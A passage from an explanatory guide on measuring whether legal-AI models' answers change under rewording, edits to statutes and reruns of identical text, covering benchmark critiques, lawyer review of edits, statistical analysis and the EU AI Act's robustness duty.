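| LexGuard | 0.8101 | 0.8353 | 0.7702 | 0.2602 | 0.1571 |

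LexGuard did best on every measure. But the main text defines alignment as the share of edited cases for which

*f*(τ(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*).

This definition counts any change as a success, even a change from one wrong answer to another, so a model that named articles at random would score close to 1. The appendix gives a different definition, which scores the answer against the new correct articles. The results fit the appendix's definition better. GPT-5.2's answers changed in 94% of cases after misleading text, so a measure that counted every change would probably have given it more than 0.74.

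Scoring against the new articles also has a weakness if it gives partial credit. Suppose the correct set grows from article 347 to articles 347 and 67. A model that ignores the edit and still names only 347 gets half of the new set right. The exact-match score avoids this problem. On that score, LexGuard beats the plain prompt by 8 points but the prompt with examples by only 3.

The test with misleading text requires exact agreement, which is a very strict standard. If a model lists articles 347 and 67 before the text is added and articles 347, 67 and 64 afterward, its answer counts as changed, even though the charge is the same. An invariance rate of 5.7% therefore doesn't mean that misleading text reversed 94% of verdicts. The researchers don't report how often GPT-5.2's list of articles changes when it gets the same case twice, so some of the changes could be run-to-run variation.

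The cases in this test come from real judgments, which involve about five articles each on average. The published rates imply that, before the researchers added any text, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set of articles in only about 2% of cases and LexGuard in about 31%. LexGuard therefore scores higher for being right both before and after the addition largely because it was right more often at the start. Misleading text turned 56% of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong, and 50% of LexGuard's.

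The appendix breaks down LexGuard's results by type of misleading text, but the figures don't match the totals. In each row, LexGuard was right in only 5% to 11% of cases before the misleading text was added, far below the 31% that the totals imply. The rows are also based on very small numbers. For example, one type of attack succeeded 100% of the time on one dataset, but LexGuard had only three right answers in that row before the attack.

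A breakdown of the should-change test covers 296 edited cases, not 8,000. LexGuard's average score in the breakdown is 81%, almost the same as its published overall score, so the main result may also come from this smaller sample. The breakdown leaves out the roughly 12% of cases where LexGuard returned no result. If those counted as wrong, LexGuard's average would fall to about 71%, slightly below GPT-5.2's 72%. That comparison assumes GPT-5.2 always returned an answer, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

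In the same breakdown, for articles that define particular crimes, LexGuard scored 81% after edits to what the defendant did but only 51% after edits to the defendant's mental state or role. There were just 24 edits of the second kind. The breakdown also includes 65 changes of expression. These shouldn't affect which articles apply, but the correct articles changed in 41.5% of those cases, probably because one case can contain several edits at once. These results therefore can't isolate the effect of rewording.

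In a third test, the model had to choose the right article from a group of similar ones. LexGuard made exactly the right selection in 88.7% of cases where one applied, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2. The detailed results again conflict with the totals. They list 27 cases in which LexGuard missed a correct article and one in which it chose a wrong one, but the published rates of 9.68% for misses and 1.61% for wrong choices imply a ratio of about six to one.

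The solver seems to help. On a set of ordinary, unedited Chinese cases, LexGuard's F1 score for articles that define particular crimes was 79.0 with the solver and 61.0 without it, which is worse than GPT-5.2 alone. The size of LexGuard's overall gain over GPT-5.2 is less clear, because the paper gives GPT-5.2's score as 69.9 in one place and 75.5 in another.

LexGuard averaged about ten LLM calls and eight US cents per case. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports the same averages for a similar system called L4L, so the researchers may have reused the earlier figures.

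### Changing the law itself

An edit to a statute can test whether a model applies the law in front of it or relies on what it learned in training. Invented statutes are useful for this because a model can't have memorized them. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment with GPT-3, a model now of mainly historical interest. GPT-3 set a new record on questions about US tax law but struggled with simple invented statutes.

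In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) edited statutes in 31 ways and found significant limitations in how five systems that predict court judgments responded. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a set of tests on Taiwanese law, the systems in *LawShift* fell back on outdated legal concepts from their training data.

Whether an edit to a statute should change the answer depends on the facts. Suppose a law fines any factory that discharges more than 100 tonnes of waste water a day, and a factory discharges 120. Raising the limit to 110 tonnes makes no difference to this factory, but raising it to 150 would remove its fine. Similarly, if the fine requires both an excessive discharge and a failure to report it, changing "and" to "or" affects only factories that did only one of the two.

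*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on environmental law enforcement, uses this design with real cases. The model receives the same facts twice, once with the original provision and once with a version that GPT-5.5 has altered. Each version has its own expected answer, so a model gets no credit for changing its conclusion when the amendment doesn't affect the case. The model is also instructed to reason only from the supplied provision. This avoids a problem in Molfetta and colleagues' test, where models tended to follow the altered legislation but the correct answer was based on the real law.

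*Cited but Not Consulted* replaced the statute or precedent named as the basis for a decision with an unrelated one. Across seven open-weight models, this changed 30.0% to 76.7% of verdicts on European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and 43.3% to 50.0% on contracts. On CaseHOLD, a test of US case law, it changed at most 21.7%. When asked to justify a verdict, the models had named the correct statute or precedent at least two-thirds of the time, so naming it correctly was weak evidence that the verdict depended on it.

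However, a verdict that stays the same after this swap may still be correct, because a good lawyer would disregard an irrelevant statute and apply the right one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a model's stated reasons explain its verdict than about whether the model responds correctly to a change in the law.

Real amendments avoid the problem of artificial edits. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gave three AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law. The systems were 80% to 100% accurate on offer and acceptance and on the capacity to make a contract. On ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, GPT-5.2 got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The researchers report that the systems tended to reproduce the law as it stood before the amendment. The lower scores could also mean that this topic was harder, since there were only ten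 cases and no matching questions under the old law.

Few legal benchmarks could detect such mistakes. *NitiBench+* (2026), which tests models on Thai law, reviewed 53 sets of legal questions from 19 jurisdictions. The expected answers in 44 of them cite statutes, but only nine sets record which version of the statute applies, and none grades a model on using the right version. If the law has changed since the expected answers were written, a model that applies the current law can score lower than one that still applies the old law.

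## How to design a perturbation test for legal text

After a rewrite, a model's answer may change or be marked wrong for reasons other than sensitivity to wording. The edit may have changed the text's legal meaning, the expected answer may be out of date, the reply may have been misread in scoring, or the model may give different answers even to identical text. A tester can attribute the result to the wording only after ruling these out.

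Suppose a tenants' advice service in Ohio wants to use a chatbot to answer questions about leases, and first wants to know whether the answers depend on how the landlord's lawyer phrased the lease. The steps below use this example.

### The claim, the documents and the question

The service needs a narrower claim to test than "the model is robust." It could test whether the model gives the same answer about a tenant's right to leave early when only the sentence structure of the termination clause changes. It also has to choose a population, such as residential leases signed in Ohio since 2020, and draw a random sample from it, here 200 leases with one clause from each. The result then applies to leases of that kind, but not to commercial leases or insurance policies. If the service picked the most interesting clauses by hand, the flip rate would be hard to interpret. The same problem arose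 with the five contract disputes that Choi paraphrased, because they all came from heavily contested appeals.

The legal question must be just as specific. "Can the tenant leave early?" could be about the lease alone or about the lease together with Ohio's landlord-tenant law, and the two may have different answers. "Does this lease let the tenant leave before the fixed term ends?" is clearly about the lease alone.

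If the answer depends on a statute, the tester should also fix the date and put the relevant version in the prompt. If the prompt leaves the date open, a rewrite might make the model switch from one version of the law to another, and the tester would mistake confusion about dates for sensitivity to wording. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) compared cases governed by old and new versions of statutes. All nine model configurations in its main test scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Newer models also struggled with old-law cases, and more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.6% on these cases at low effort and 32.9% at maximum effort.

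### Writing the edits

Each set of edits should contain one kind of change, because mixing several kinds would hide how the effect of each varies with the task. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 kinds of edit to general English separately, from spelling mistakes to dialect. Its instability score is the average change in correctness, in either direction, between an original and its edited version. Changing active sentences to passive gave an average score of 7.7% when models had to identify names of people, places and organizations, but 26.2% when they had to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

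To keep the edits small, the researchers counted the single-character changes between each original text and its edited version, and discarded edits that changed more than expected. This filter removes rewrites that make several changes at once, but not small edits that change the text's legal meaning.

The tester can write the edits by hand, apply fixed rules or ask an LLM to write them.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
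|---|---|---|
| By hand | A lawyer can protect defined terms and conditions while writing | Slow, and the writer may favor wordings likely to confuse a model |
| Fixed rules | The same operation every time, which others can repeat | The rule also applies where it changes the law, such as moving the last item in a list away from its modifier |
| LLM | Fluent and cheap in large numbers | The model may change the meaning or make extra changes |

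LLMs write acceptable paraphrases most of the time, at least by everyday standards. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, with three prompting methods. A human annotator accepted 90% of them for one set of tasks and 84% for another. In *FLUKE*, GPT-4o wrote the edits, and annotators kept 70% to 90% of them for most kinds of change. Lawyers checking for legal equivalence would probably reject more.

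Skipping manual checks of the paraphrases is not safe when the tester counts individual flips, because some rewrites may change the correct answer. If 10% of them did and a model correctly changed its answer each time, those rewrites alone would add ten percentage points to its flip rate. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that manual checks are unnecessary, which is reasonable for their purpose of comparing models by their average performance over some 200 wordings of each task.

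A model may also cope unusually well with text it wrote itself. Otmakhova and colleagues tested GPT-4o on its own edits and found no clear relation between how well it wrote each kind of edit and how well it handled that kind. But they compared kinds of edit with each other, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have done worse if a person had written the same edits. Using a different model to write the edits, and writing some by hand, would help to settle this.

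Each clause needs several rewrites because the effect of any single rewrite is hard to predict. When Mizrahi and colleagues replaced "excludes" with "lacks" in task instructions, performance fell by 28% on average for one small model and rose by 46% for a larger model of the same family.

Each clause also needs at least one edit that should change the answer, preferably of about the same size as the neutral ones:

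| Version | Clause | Does the lease let the tenant leave early? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Tenant may terminate this lease on 30 days' notice" | Yes |
| Neutral | "On 30 days' notice, Tenant may terminate this lease" | Yes |
| Material | "On 30 days' notice, Landlord may terminate this lease" | No, if no other clause gives the tenant this right |

*Cited but Not Consulted* shows how to use such pairs. On the human rights cases, rewording the question changed at most 23.3% of any model's verdicts, while asking about a different treaty article changed 31.0% to 58.6%, depending on the model. Every model therefore responded more to the change of law than to the change of wording. But a state can breach both articles or neither, so the correct verdict sometimes stayed the same after the swap. For this reason, the researchers also analyzed the cases in which exactly one of the two articles had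 been breached, where the correct verdict always changes. A tester who writes the material edits can make sure from the start that each one changes the correct verdict.

### Having lawyers check the edits

At least two lawyers who know the jurisdiction's law should check every edit before anyone runs the model. If they had already seen the model's answers, they could be tempted to excuse a changed answer by deciding that the edit wasn't quite neutral, or to overlook a flaw in an edit that left the answer unchanged.

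The two-stage check in *FLUKE* is a good starting point. Annotators first confirmed that each text contained the intended change and still read naturally. They then chose the correct label for the edited text without knowing the original's label, and the researchers discarded items that annotators marked as neutral or "not sure". For leases, each lawyer would read original clauses, neutral edits and material edits in random order, with the rest of the lease available, and answer the question about early departure for each one. Different lawyers could see different versions of a clause to limit the effect of memory.

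The lawyers should then compare each original with its rewrite side by side and apply the test of legal equivalence, because they could miss a new argument for the other party if they read the two texts separately.

Similarity scores and LLM reviewers can remove obvious failures, but they can't replace this check. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used both software, which gave its reworded prompts an average similarity of 0.93, and three annotators, who rated whether each pair of prompts required the same task. The 40 pairs of instructions in *JudgeSense* had no independent review. An LLM-based check approved all of them, but Bellibatlu and colleagues disregard that result because the checkers had consulted the program that generated the prompts.

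The report of the test should include how often the lawyers agreed, both as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given how often each person accepts an edit. Kappa can be much lower than the percentage of agreement. On one of Mizrahi and colleagues' benchmarks, the two annotators agreed on 91.6% of paraphrases, but kappa was only 0.49. Both accepted most paraphrases, so they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. The high percentage alone doesn't show that they could recognize bad paraphrases.

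Careful lawyers can disagree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On some answers, two examiners read the grading rules one way and the third read them differently. They disagreed about how heavily to penalize an answer that omitted a decisive citation, and both readings were internally consistent. Of the 26 LLMs that graded the same answers, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range on the disputed ones, and none reproduced the minority reading. An LLM used in place of the lawyers could therefore miss a reasonable legal argument.

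The tester should base the main result only on edits that every lawyer accepts as neutral, and report a separate flip rate for disputed edits rather than settle the disputes by majority vote. If most of the flips are on disputed edits, the model may be responding to a real ambiguity.

### Running the identical text again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether language models give the same answer each time they get the same input. They used 500 cases from the US federal courts of appeals, all decided by a divided panel of judges. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in five paragraphs, with three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. The researchers then asked each of three other models 20 times which party should win.

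The models gave contradictory answers even at a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 a model should always choose the most probable one.

| Model, with date of version | Questions with conflicting answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |

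The researchers can't see inside these commercial systems, but they suggest likely causes. Computers round numbers during long calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can change with the load on the system, and different servers may round differently. A tiny difference can change one token, which then affects the rest of the reply.

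A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the arguments, as the judges had. This makes the instability understandable on these questions, but a client would still get opposite advice on different attempts. Easier questions would probably produce less instability.

The percentages also overstate how often a single rerun changes the answer, because a question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest. If a model favors one party 19 times and the other once, two of its answers chosen at random differ only 10% of the time.

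All three models are now old. More recent measurements come mostly from outside law, often from LLMs that grade other models' work. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times at temperature 0 on 50 comparisons between two chatbots' replies. The verdict varied across runs for 20% of the comparisons, but any two runs differed on only 6.4% of verdicts on average. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, though the researchers had deliberately chosen two closely matched models to compare. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash was consistent on 99.2% of factual questions and 90.2% of ratings from 1 to 5, compared with 90.8% and 67.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

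A tester working on leases should measure run-to-run variation with the same model, questions and clauses as the main test, rather than borrow one of these numbers. The rate depends heavily on how many of the questions are close calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a grading model called Jev judged the same items five times and changed its verdict only on those where its average probability was within 0.1 of an even split.

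*JudgeSense* gives each model wording A twice, then wording B twice. Disagreement between the two A runs is run-to-run variation, and any extra disagreement between A and B is the effect of the wording. Subtracting one from the other can mislead when a model is very unstable, because its agreement is already low and can't fall much further. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings agreed across wordings only 61.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for Claude Haiku. But DeepSeek looks more robust after the subtraction, because rewording lowered its agreement by only 5.4 points, compared with 20.6 for Claude Haiku. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret the difference when a model's answers to identical text agree less than 90% of the time.

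Testers should spread the reruns over several days and mix them with the rewrites. In preliminary runs for *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one case produced the same verdicts in nine of ten runs at temperature 0 on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later. If a tester ran all the originals on Monday and all the rewrites the following Sunday, a change like this would look like an effect of rewording.

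Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under study. A model that answers "yes" 55% of the time at its normal setting might say "yes" every time at temperature 0, which would hide how close the question is. The advice service should test with the settings its clients would encounter.

The final step is to convert each reply into an answer. A person should check a sample of these conversions for scoring errors like those Hua and colleagues describe. Refusals and unreadable replies need their own categories, as in *JudgeSense*, so that a refusal is not counted as a "no". Bellibatlu and colleagues also allowed every model up to 1,024 tokens, because a tighter limit can cut off a reply before the verdict.

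### Analyzing the results

The advice service has 200 clauses. For each clause, it records the model's first answer to the original wording, then runs the original five more times and each of five neutral rewrites once. It compares all ten later answers with the first.

| | Identical reruns | Neutral rewrites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Flips | 40 | 90 | 50 |
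| Flip rate | 4% | 9% | 5 points |

The best estimate of the effect of rewording is the five-point excess, not the full 9%. The excess is an average, and very different patterns of flips could produce it. Ten clauses might each flip on all five rewrites, which would suggest the model has trouble with something in those clauses, or 50 clauses might each flip once.

The 1,000 results are not independent, because the five rewrites of a clause share its content and are compared with the same first answer. If the model is almost equally likely to give either answer on a clause, it can easily flip on several of the rewrites. If the first answer happened to be an unusual one, most of the later answers would count as flips.

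Treating the comparisons as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.9 to 7.1 points for the excess. At the other extreme, if all five rewrites of a clause always gave the same result, and so did its five reruns, there would be only 200 independent results of each kind, and the interval would be 0.2 to 9.8 points. Miller similarly found that, in a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average.

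The solution is to resample whole clauses, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with whole questions and their paraphrases. The method is called a cluster bootstrap:

1. For each clause, subtract the share of reruns that flipped from the share of rewrites that flipped. A clause that flipped on two of five rewrites and none of five reruns scores 0.4.
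2. Draw 200 clauses at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the clauses drawn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval will be about 1.5 to 8.5 points. The excess is then probably real, but its size is uncertain. If the sample had several clauses from each lease, the tester would need to resample whole leases, because clauses by the same drafter may share quirks.

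**How many clauses are enough?** Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate the smallest effect that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. In the lease example, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the test can reliably detect an excess of about 5 points. Detecting an excess of 2.5 points would take about 800 clauses. If a smaller test finds no excess, the result is inconclusive. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, which had only 30 cases per model, the interval around a 31.0% rate of changed verdicts ran from 13.8% to 48.3%.

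Once each clause has a few runs, adding more clauses helps more than adding more runs. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Further repetition can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

**When to use McNemar's test.** A simpler design has one rerun and one rewrite per clause. The tester can then use McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no results for the same item. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, only the items with different results carry any information about the difference. The statistic is

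χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose 18 of the 200 clauses flip on the rewrite and 8 flip on the rerun, including 3 that flip on both. Then 15 flip only on the rewrite (*b*) and 5 flip only on the rerun (*c*). The statistic is 9²/20 = 4.05, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test assumes independent items, so it would be wrong to apply it to the 1,000 comparisons in the larger design.

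Researchers more often use McNemar's test to compare accuracy before and after an edit. In that case, *b* counts answers that go from right to wrong and *c* counts those that go from wrong to right, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items on the first run and 8 on a retest. Four rejections disappeared and three new ones appeared, so seven verdicts changed, but McNemar's test gave a *p*-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. *Say It Another Way* (2025) likewise warns that a non-significant result in its own paired tests of paraphrases doesn't show that a model is insensitive to wording.

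*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) follows several of these steps in a test outside law. Two LLMs reviewed the paraphrases, and the researchers ran each accepted one four times and grouped related questions when calculating the intervals. Across 262 prompts, they found no reliable shift in how often four models put the protected subject first. This result compares overall rates, so individual answers could still have changed in both directions.

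**Counting clauses with any flip.** A tester might instead report how many clauses flip at least once in five tries. If the tries were independent, the figures would be:

- rewrites: 1 − 0.91<sup>5</sup> = 37.6%
- reruns: 1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup> = 18.5%

A headline saying that "rewording can change the answer for 38% of clauses" would be misleading, because about half as many would flip without any rewording. Both figures would be lower if flips cluster in the same clauses, and both rise with the number of tries. With a 4% flip rate, 54% of clauses would flip at least once over 19 reruns, which is close to the figure for Gemini 1.5 in the 20-run test. Counting the clauses that flip at least once is useful when someone might keep rewording a question until the answer suits them, but the count needs to be compared with one from the same number of reruns without rewording.

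Testing many models and many kinds of edit also raises the risk of false positives. Ten kinds of edit and five models make 50 comparisons, and two or three would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if wording had no effect. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for this and also resamples by group. If the claim is about models in general, models from the same company shouldn't count as separate evidence. Rewording had a meaningful effect on all four tasks in *JudgeSense* when Bellibatlu and colleagues treated 25 models as independent, but on only two when they grouped the models by developer.

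### Long documents, familiar texts and human readers

When a document is long, the tester has to confirm that the edited passage reaches the model. *Cited but Not Consulted*, for example, used only the first 6,000 characters of each US Supreme Court opinion, so an edit after that point would not have reached the model. The same check is needed for products that search a document and pass only selected extracts to the model. Rewording a clause can change which extract the search finds, so a different answer may result from the search rather than from how the model interprets the wording. The tester can distinguish these causes by logging the exact text sent to the model.

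Results for short texts may not carry over to long ones, such as a 60-page lease. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme excluded opinions of more than 50,000 characters, and their summaries averaged 665 words. Longer summaries were slightly less stable for Gemini 1.5, but length explained only about 1.5% of the variation, and the other two models showed no clear trend.

Models may also have seen the test documents during training. A model that has memorized a published case can answer correctly from memory but fail on a rewrite because it no longer recognizes the text. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme changed the names of people and organizations for this reason, but a model might still recognize unusual facts. Unpublished leases, or leases written after the model's training ended, are safer. Material edits also help expose memorization. When Otmakhova and colleagues added negations to well-known school math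 problems, all the models they tested struggled to account for the change. The researchers attribute this to memorization.

Finally, people change their answers too, so without a human baseline it is hard to tell whether a five-point excess is unusual. The service could ask lawyers or trained advisers about a set of clauses, then ask again some weeks later, with half the clauses unchanged and the rest neutrally reworded. The same people should answer both times. Their flip rate on the reworded clauses minus their flip rate on the unchanged ones is the human counterpart of the model's excess. The comparison is fairest when these people have similar expertise to those who would otherwise do the work.

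### The EU's robustness duty

Some legal AI systems will soon have to meet the robustness requirement in *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems. These systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The article sets no maximum flip rate and doesn't mention rewording, but under it the European Commission must encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

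The high-risk category covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. For example, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not a chatbot on a court's website that explains deadlines and forms.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026).

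### Reporting checklist

| Part of the test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim and sample | The claim, the document population, how the tester chose the sample, and the number of documents and clauses |
| Law | The exact question, the jurisdiction, the date, and any legal text in the prompt |
| Edits | The kind of change, who or what wrote the edits, how many the tester discarded and why, and the full text of every pair |
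| Legal review | The number of lawyers and their qualifications, what they saw, their percentage agreement and kappa, and the number of disputed edits |
| Model | The exact version, settings, dates of all runs, and any text cut off before or after processing |
| Scoring | How replies became answers, the error rate in a hand-checked sample, and the number of refusals and unreadable replies |
| Neutral edits | Accuracy before and after, flips in each direction, the flip rate on identical text, and the excess with its confidence interval |
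| Material edits | How often the model reached the new correct answer, not just how often its answer changed |
| Statistics | The unit of resampling, the smallest detectable effect, the number of comparisons, and which decisions came after the first results |
| Context | Whether the model could have seen the documents in training, and how people performed on the same task |
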